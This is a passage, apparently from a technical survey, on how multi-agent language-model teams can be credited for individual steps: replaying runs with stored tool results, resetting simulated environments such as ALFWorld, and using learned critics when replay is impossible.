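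To avoid hidden state, the program would need to record each tool's inputs, outputs, version and side effects, along with the agents' memories and the decisions about who acts next. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) compares language-model runs that share the same random events, as the wildfire simulator does, but it requires tools that are deterministic or have stored results. Even stored results may not help if a new message leads an agent to make a request with no stored result.

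Simulated environments are easier to reset. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) uses replays in ALFWorld, a simulator of household tasks, to check the credit that other methods assign to individual steps. A live website or a customer's account usually can't be reset this way.

A learned critic can still assign credit in these cases, because it doesn't need to replay the team's actions. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* develops critics for language-model teams on the grounds that estimates from sampled runs are noisy and require a lot of data. But if the team can't replay its actions, it can't use replays to check the credit that the critic assigns.
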